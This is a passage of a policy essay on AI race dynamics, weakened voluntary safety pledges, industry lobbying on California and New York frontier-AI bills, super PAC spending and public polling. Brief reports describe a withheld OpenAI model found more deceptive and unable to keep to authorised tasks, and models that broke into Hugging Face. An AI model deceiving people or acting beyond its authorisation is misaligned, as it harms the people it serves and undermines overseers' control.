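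Suppose first that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e to it if the AI works, which has probability s, so the gain is εse/µ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and now it runs an extra risk ε of disaster when it does. That costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

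s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose complete safety, but five teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity would bring it down to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

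| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind knows that caution could make it lose. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3. With e = 1, the runner-up gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will accept any risk that gives it a chance of winning. It can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3, so that the runner-up would need a safety level below zero to win. The probability of disaster is then 70%.

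More teams usually raise the chance of disaster, but they lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. When µ, which measures how much skill matters, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

These percentages follow from the chosen µ and e, which nobody can measure for real companies, so only the direction of the effects is useful. Even the direction depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the race has one finish line and one winner, precautions always slow a team down, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real AI companies have so far repeatedly overtaken each other without anyone winning for good. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* pointed out that a team may need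 some kinds of safety for its AI to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues built a different model, in which the length of the race matters. When supremacy can be reached quickly, developers that ignore safety win at society's expense, and regulation helps. But private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, and regulating under all conditions may not have the intended effect. The case for a common rule is therefore strongest if developers are right that AI will soon speed up its own development, since that would shorten the race.

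The result about information is a further reason to keep developers' secrets from their rivals, but not from regulators, who aren't in the race.

### What speed is worth to the developers

Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November 2026 shows how much money now depends on keeping up with competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. These commitments make sense only if sales keep growing, but customers can move to whichever company has the better or cheaper model. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

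Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to pay its operating expenses at that quarter's rate for two years with no revenue. It could therefore afford to delay a model by three months, though it is less clear that it could afford to fall behind for several years.

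The listing went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the shares lower for this reason, but demand on the first day outweighed any such discount.

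Companies race for capital as well as customers. Analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought that listing first could be decisive, because investors might not want to invest in two large AI companies at once. OpenAI nevertheless put off its own listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*), so a company can apparently decline to race when it thinks the moment is wrong.

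OpenAI publishes less about its finances, but in November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The company expected to end that year with annual revenue of a little over $20 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned over $400 billion in revenue in 2025. In February 2026 it planned to invest $175–185 billion that year, which it can largely pay for from advertising profits. These figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more than Google on AI revenue they haven't earned yet, though the figures cover different dates and kinds of spending and can't be used to rank the companies.

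Some of the legal penalties are tiny compared with these sums. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for a company with four such quarters, which is enough to affect a decision about a release date.

### What happened to the voluntary promises

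At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these measures are still voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first acknowledge the change publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, the policy makes OpenAI's precautions depend on how its least careful competitor behaves.

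In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular risk reports, one of which METR later compared with a private version.

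*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law review article on the argument that countries must deregulate to win the AI race, notes that Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. The company had begun to describe AI as a global competition in which democracies should lead.

Companies also made other promises in the same period. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and that OpenAI committed to do the same. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. In November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside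 testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta didn't sign.

The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened could have forced them to stop while rivals carried on. The ones they added mostly let outsiders look at what they are doing, which takes less time. This roughly fits the two-company example. The promises have had some value, since METR's access to Anthropic came from one of them. But a legislature that relies on voluntary commitments until a law takes effect should expect companies to loosen them when keeping them would mean falling behind rivals.

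### Restraint, or a request for a rule

Companies sometimes hold back models despite competition. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Google and Anthropic kept releasing models while OpenAI held this one back, and OpenAI has said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases generally.

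The decision also made commercial sense. Businesses pay for agents that do what they are told, so a deceptive model would probably have earned OpenAI much less than the 14 units in the example. The delay was also short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode shows that a developer will hold a model back for some weeks over a fault that its customers would notice. It would be harder for a developer to hold back a model that served its customers perfectly but also helped a few of them make weapons.

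Many people at AI companies do not think restraint by single firms will be enough. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, stayed but put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

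That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but left the details open. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow only itself, so one that stopped alone might fall behind its competitors without making the world any safer.

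Amodei set out a binding version in November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he wants developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait closely resembles the three months of testing in the example and would have the same purpose of removing the reward for going first.

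A company commits itself to little by calling for a law that may never pass, so these statements are weaker evidence of good intentions than a shelved model is. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and whether he is right depends on what companies do when actual bills come up. Anthropic's S-1 filing gives some idea of what the company will do without a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't pace development any further unless the industry does too. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first. The evidence points more to the need for a common rule than to voluntary restraint that could replace one.

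### The same dilemma between countries

Governments can reason like the two companies. Each may prefer that all of them regulate frontier AI, yet fear that its own developers will fall behind if it regulates alone. A legislature could fine a company that breaks an agreement, but governments have no legislature above them to do the same.

Abiri traces this reasoning in both Washington and Beijing. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the White House described the order's requirements as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Later that year, supporters of a ban on state AI laws told Congress that the country would lose the race to China without the ban. In China, a 2023 draft regulation would have required companies to get a licence before offering generative AI. The final version dropped the blanket licence but kept security assessments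 and strict rules on content. The only firm commitment Abiri finds in the declaration from the 2023 international summit at Bletchley is to hold another meeting.

Rivalry has not always prevented regulation. China's rules delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot chatbot by about six months, according to a paper that Abiri cites. American politicians who warn that China will race ahead without constraint are wrong about its domestic law, even if that law has little to do with catastrophic risk.

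Abiri argues that deregulating for the sake of national security makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index on whether a lead can last. On a site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on the MMLU exam shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but this is weak evidence because the leading models were already close to the maximum score. The wider trend is more convincing, since the American lead in capability was still small despite far greater resources. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China in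 2025, the research organisation RAND estimates, and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Methods spread through published research, released models and people who change jobs, and catching up usually costs less than going first.

The evidence that rules cause little delay is more mixed. Abiri notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and that a British scheme for supervised trials of financial products cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Both examples compare well-run regulation with slower regulation, so neither shows that regulated companies move as fast as unregulated ones. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, as when American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis raised costs most for small banks. The frontier laws passed so far seem unlikely to cause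 much delay, since they largely require what the big developers already did. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would cause more. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months, so the wait could use up much of that lead if China had no similar rule.

Whether coming first makes a country safer is the hardest of the three to judge. Abiri argues that racing spreads tools for cyberattacks and bioweapons in the near and medium term, and later produces systems that nobody can control. The July incidents give this some support, because the models that broke into Hugging Face came from an American developer. Supporters of a race reply that the most advanced country can deter attacks, find weaknesses in its own networks before an enemy does, and shape international rules. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values.

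There is a good case for keeping a lead over China without deregulating. In the race model, when everyone knows who is ahead, a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. A country with a two-year lead could use one of those years for testing. Export controls on advanced chips are meant to secure such a lead by slowing the rival, and they don't require the leader to drop its precautions. But as Abiri stresses, controls may also push Chinese companies to build their own chips and use scarce ones more efficiently.

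The gap in computing power remains wide. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't give national totals, but it suggests that the American advantage in hardware has lasted longer than one would expect from Abiri's figures on capability. Hardware may also matter more as AI does more of the research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers.

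A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. Amodei says that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he thinks the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. In response, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Counting missiles is easier than finding out what a data centre is computing, but large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity without inspectors.

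## How lobbying and campaign money change AI bills

An AI company that fears being undercut by careless rivals may want a rule that applies to every company, but it also wants to influence what the rule contains. It has far more reason to lobby over its contents than any one person the rule would protect.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can lobby more effectively than the public. Suppose a safety law would be worth $4 a year to each of 250 million adults, or $1 billion in all, and would cost five developers $100 million each. The public would gain twice what the companies lose. But hardly anyone will spend a day lobbying for $4, especially when they would get it anyway if others did the work. A company with $100 million at stake can profitably spend $10 million on its own if this raises the chance of defeating the law by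 more than ten percentage points.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the burden and who benefits. When the burden falls on a few organised interests and the benefits are spread across an unorganised public, he expected a law to pass only if a "policy entrepreneur" took up that public's cause. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, fit this description well.

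The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want to be regulated, because rules such as occupational licensing can keep competitors out. His work is the usual starting point for the idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Critics accuse AI companies of doing this both by weakening rules and by supporting ones that their rivals would find harder to obey.

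### Advice and access

Most lobbying is explaining things to busy people. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described it in 2006 as a subsidy: lobbyists give sympathetic legislators research and drafting that their own staff can't manage. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and members have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). An aide who covers AI and four other subjects needs somebody to explain which models a compute threshold would cover, and many of the people who know work for developers. Their advice may be accurate and still leave the aide understanding the companies' problems much better than anyone else's.

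Groups worried about AI risk also try to influence legislation. Their donors have paid for fellows to work in congressional offices, and three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047.

Developers also lobbied on the EU's AI Act. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. The final Act gave such models separate duties. In November 2023 France (home to the developer Mistral), Germany (home to Aleph Alpha) and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for these models with codes of conduct. The proposal failed, but the dispute prolonged the talks.

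American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying each quarter. The latest figures for each company cover different periods, so they can't be used as a ranking:

| Company | Federal lobbying | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September |
| Google | about $6.5 million | January to June |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | January to June |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | January to June |
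| Nvidia | less than $1.97 million | April to June |
| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | $660,000 | January to March |

Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the half-year totals come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The figure for Andreessen Horowitz is from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Nvidia's figure is an upper limit, because *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia spent less in the second quarter than Anthropic, which spent $1.97 million. For the third quarter, the Project On Government Oversight puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. It seems to count spending more broadly, because its figures imply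 that Nvidia spent more than Anthropic in the second quarter.

These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's half-year total is about what it earned in 28 minutes of the third quarter. The disclosures reveal little about what the money was for. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven lobbyists and about 15 bills, on subjects that include chip exports, children's safety online, military AI and jobs. Companies don't have to say on the form whether they support or oppose a bill, and the form excludes lobbying in the states, where the frontier laws have passed.

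### California's two bills

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes as well as disclosing risks. He limited it in June to models that cost more than $100 million to train, after start-ups complained that it might cover them. In July Anthropic wrote to the legislature, offering to support the bill if it dropped the planned new regulator and penalised developers for the harm they caused rather than for poor precautions before any harm. On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee made large cuts to the bill, which Wiener said addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others.

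| Clause | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Follow the company's own published framework |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Required | Not required |
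| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Board within an existing agency | Reports to the emergency services office |
| Penalties before any harm | Available | Only for an imminent threat | Available for breaking the disclosure rules |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Civil liability | Civil penalty |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | The same | $1 million |

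Anthropic had asked for the changes to the regulator and to early penalties, and the switch to "reasonable care" also followed its advice. Developers who publish their models' weights had worried about being liable for other people's modifications, so the committee exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model.

Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the issue. Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Nancy Pelosi also campaigned against the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI. Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, so its opponents needed to persuade Newsom to veto it. California's legislature has not overridden a veto since about 1980.

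In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That probably wasn't his whole reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also cover only the largest developers. He may have thought the same flaw mattered less in a milder law. Most of SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed California's first rules for frontier models by a year and left the state with weaker ones.

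The July 2025 version of SB 53 included yearly independent audits starting in 2030. Wiener removed them before the final votes. Much of the late bargaining took place in private, so it's unclear whether the governor's office or the industry insisted on the change. In August, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of its own rules, and the final text lets the state accept a suitable federal system for reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September.

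Lobbying was probably not the only reason for these cuts. A court applying "reasonable care" would have had to decide which precautions were adequate for a frontier model, and nobody could have answered that with much confidence. A careful legislator might have dropped the clause without any lobbying. But scientific uncertainty is a poor explanation for dropping the audits, since an auditor can at least check whether a company kept its own promises. Audit requirements also returned quickly. Illinois enacted them in 2026, and *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that California will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks.

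### The RAISE Act between passage and signature

New York's legislature removed the audit requirement from its bill before passing it in June 2025. The final version still barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered companies that had spent over $100 million on training computation, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that companies could be fined millions of dollars for minor technical breaches, which he considered a real risk for smaller firms.

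New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes changes the governor and the bill's sponsors have agreed on. This gives a governor more influence over the wording than simply signing or vetoing would, and it gives lobbyists another six months to seek changes. Trade groups urged Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act or bring it into line with California's SB 53. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, paid for advertisements against the bill. In December her office proposed replacing nearly all of its text with that of SB 53.

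Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, kept some of the bill but lost its ban on deploying dangerous models. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue replaced the spending test. The sponsors kept a deadline for reporting incidents that was shorter than California's, and they gained a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while calling for a federal law.

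In both states, the bill lost the clause that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. The largest developers could easily accept what remained.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

Bores next ran for Congress and became the main target of the industry's campaign money. Most of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the network's aim as light national regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, a network with significant backing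 from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The AI industry's super PACs are modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Such a committee builds up a huge fund, spends some of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and spends to defeat an opponent as a warning to others. The warning matters more than the seat, because if $8 million defeats one legislator who wrote an AI bill, a hundred others may choose other subjects for their bills without the committee spending anything on them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs as out to punish lawmakers who push state rules.

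Bores's primary in June tested this approach. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to stop him from winning the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him, by Stan's account. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second, so Leading the Future kept him out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on it. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

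Afterwards the network became cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The largest sum of AI money in a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, which she lost. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
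| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Bores primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Result | Bores lost, to another supporter of AI safety | Bores lost |
| Closest general-election races | Most Republicans it backed lost | Most Republicans it backed lost |

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who takes the figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It excludes state elections, for which Meta has set up its own super PACs. Win rates are a poor guide to what such spending achieves. Molly White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake could claim to have won about 92% of its races because it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite. It won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Molly White (2026) also reports, in *Crypto and AI’s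 $250 million election goes sideways*, that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That count doesn't separate AI money from the much larger crypto spending.

The losses don't prove the money was useless either. Democrats took control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements, and Republicans backed by Public First did badly too. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but donors also get more attention from officials afterwards. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings and described the attendees as either constituents or donors. Senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend when the group described them as donors.

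Disclosure is also patchy. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group alleges breaks the disclosure rules. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. But this condition has limited practical effect, because the donation can cover the group's other expenses and free more of its other income for campaigns.

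### The attempt to override state laws

Defeating AI bills one state at a time is expensive. Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, would block them all at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both called for federal pre-emption. Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times, arguing that it was too blunt because AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze.

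The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates how firmly senators opposed the idea, since several had supported a version of it until a compromise collapsed the night before. The vote preserved the states' power to regulate frontier models, but mainly because of people who cared little about those models or their catastrophic risks. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians.

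Supporters of pre-emption failed again that autumn when they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order setting up a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the laws would stay in force unless a court or Congress overturned them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

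The draft "Great American AI Act" of June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats, unions and consumer groups rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had passed no law pre-empting state AI rules by early December 2026, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

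A single national rule has advantages. Frontier models are used across state lines as soon as they are released, and fifty definitions of a reportable incident would mostly create extra legal work. However, the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. The 2026 draft would replace them, but only Congress could update the rules during its three-year freeze, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. At the recent rate, the best models would gain 42 points on Epoch's index in that time, about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

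### The charge that big developers want the rules

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", the reverse of the usual complaint that AI companies lobby against regulation. He blamed the company for a rush of state bills that he said was hurting start-ups. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, said more generally that companies benefit from regulation because it hinders their competitors.

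Compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small companies. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, where $5 million would be 1%. Anthropic also asked for SB 1047 to be weakened, and objected to the RAISE Act's fines partly on behalf of small firms. These positions are roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to burden start-ups with paperwork.

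Other parts of Anthropic's record fit Sacks's accusation better. Its *Lobbying Report* lists several bills on export controls and repeatedly mentions "distillation" (training a model on a stronger model's output). Restrictions on chips and distillation would mainly hurt Chinese developers and others catching up cheaply. Anthropic has safety arguments for these restrictions, but the restrictions would also protect its sales, and its public statements can't show which reason matters more. The lower compute threshold that Anthropic proposes could also eventually cover smaller companies.

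If safety rules simply served large developers, one would expect large developers to agree about them, and they don't:

| Company | Recorded positions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought cuts to SB 1047, then cautiously favoured it; endorsed SB 53; opposed the 2025 moratorium |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; welcomed the final RAISE Act; favours federal rules over state ones |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047; the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-run regulator |
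| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; its chief executive reportedly opposed a national regulator |

OpenAI's record is the hardest to interpret. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company opposed California's bill a year later. It also backed the June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary testing, according to the Revolving Door Project. Its president funds a network that fights state rules, as a private donor. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, described the industry's message as an invitation to regulate, "but don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His description fits OpenAI's record better than Anthropic's or Meta's.

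Stigler would probably have worried most about the proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made in the summer of 2026 for an AI body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works only because Congress passes the laws it enforces and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Without a similar agency above it, an AI version would let the largest developers write the rules for everybody, including themselves. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that even Hassabis's proposal was flawed.

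So far, there is much stronger evidence that companies weaken AI safety laws than that they use them to exclude competitors. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both lost clauses after companies objected. No frontier AI law has yet shut out a competitor, and the exemptions in the current laws make it unlikely that they will. A law that required every developer to get a licence or run expensive tests could do so, and legislators drafting one should be suspicious of any large company that offers to help.

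### What lobbying does not explain

California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier laws against opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. The moratorium also failed in the Senate despite the money behind it. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that policy stayed the same on most of them, and that the side with more resources won only slightly more often than the other.

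Lobbyists still have an advantage when they want to block a bill. If a bill has to get through a committee, two chambers and a governor, with an 80% chance at each stage, its overall chance is 41%. An opponent who halves the chance at any one stage reduces that to 20%, while the bill's supporters have to win all four. SB 1047 got through the first three stages, but the governor vetoed it.

Lobbying explains Congress's record less well. OpenAI and Anthropic barely lobbied Congress a few years ago, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and it didn't pass a frontier AI law then either. Older technology companies were already lobbying heavily, but Congress is slow even where industry wants a law. Many companies have asked for a single national privacy statute for years, and Congress has never passed one. Ramzanali and Lenhart trace today's improvised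 AI controls to decades of such failures to legislate, which left officials to apply laws written for other purposes, such as export controls.

The companies' influence also depends on how much a politician risks by giving in to them. Newsom and Hochul could cut back or veto popular bills because few people were likely to vote against either governor for doing so.

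## Why public support for regulation produces little political pressure

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but people can know about a technology and have an opinion on it without voting because of it. Political scientists use "salience" to mean the weight people give an issue when they vote or name the country's problems. Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies need tougher rules may still choose a candidate because of petrol prices, so an official can ignore that person's opinion on AI without losing their vote.

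### What Americans tell pollsters

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked largely the same people twice, in the spring and the summer, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Only 8% answered "too much" each time.

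Other pollsters found similar majorities with different questions. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll on how urgent regulation is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Yam News's Chinese-language report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅* (2026) has the most complete figures for the Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October.

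| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 1,330 adults | 65% said government had done too little to regulate AI |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 adults | 68% said the same |
| Fox News, 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | 77% called it extremely (40%) or very (37%) urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
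| Reuters/Ipsos, early October | Registered voters | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation |

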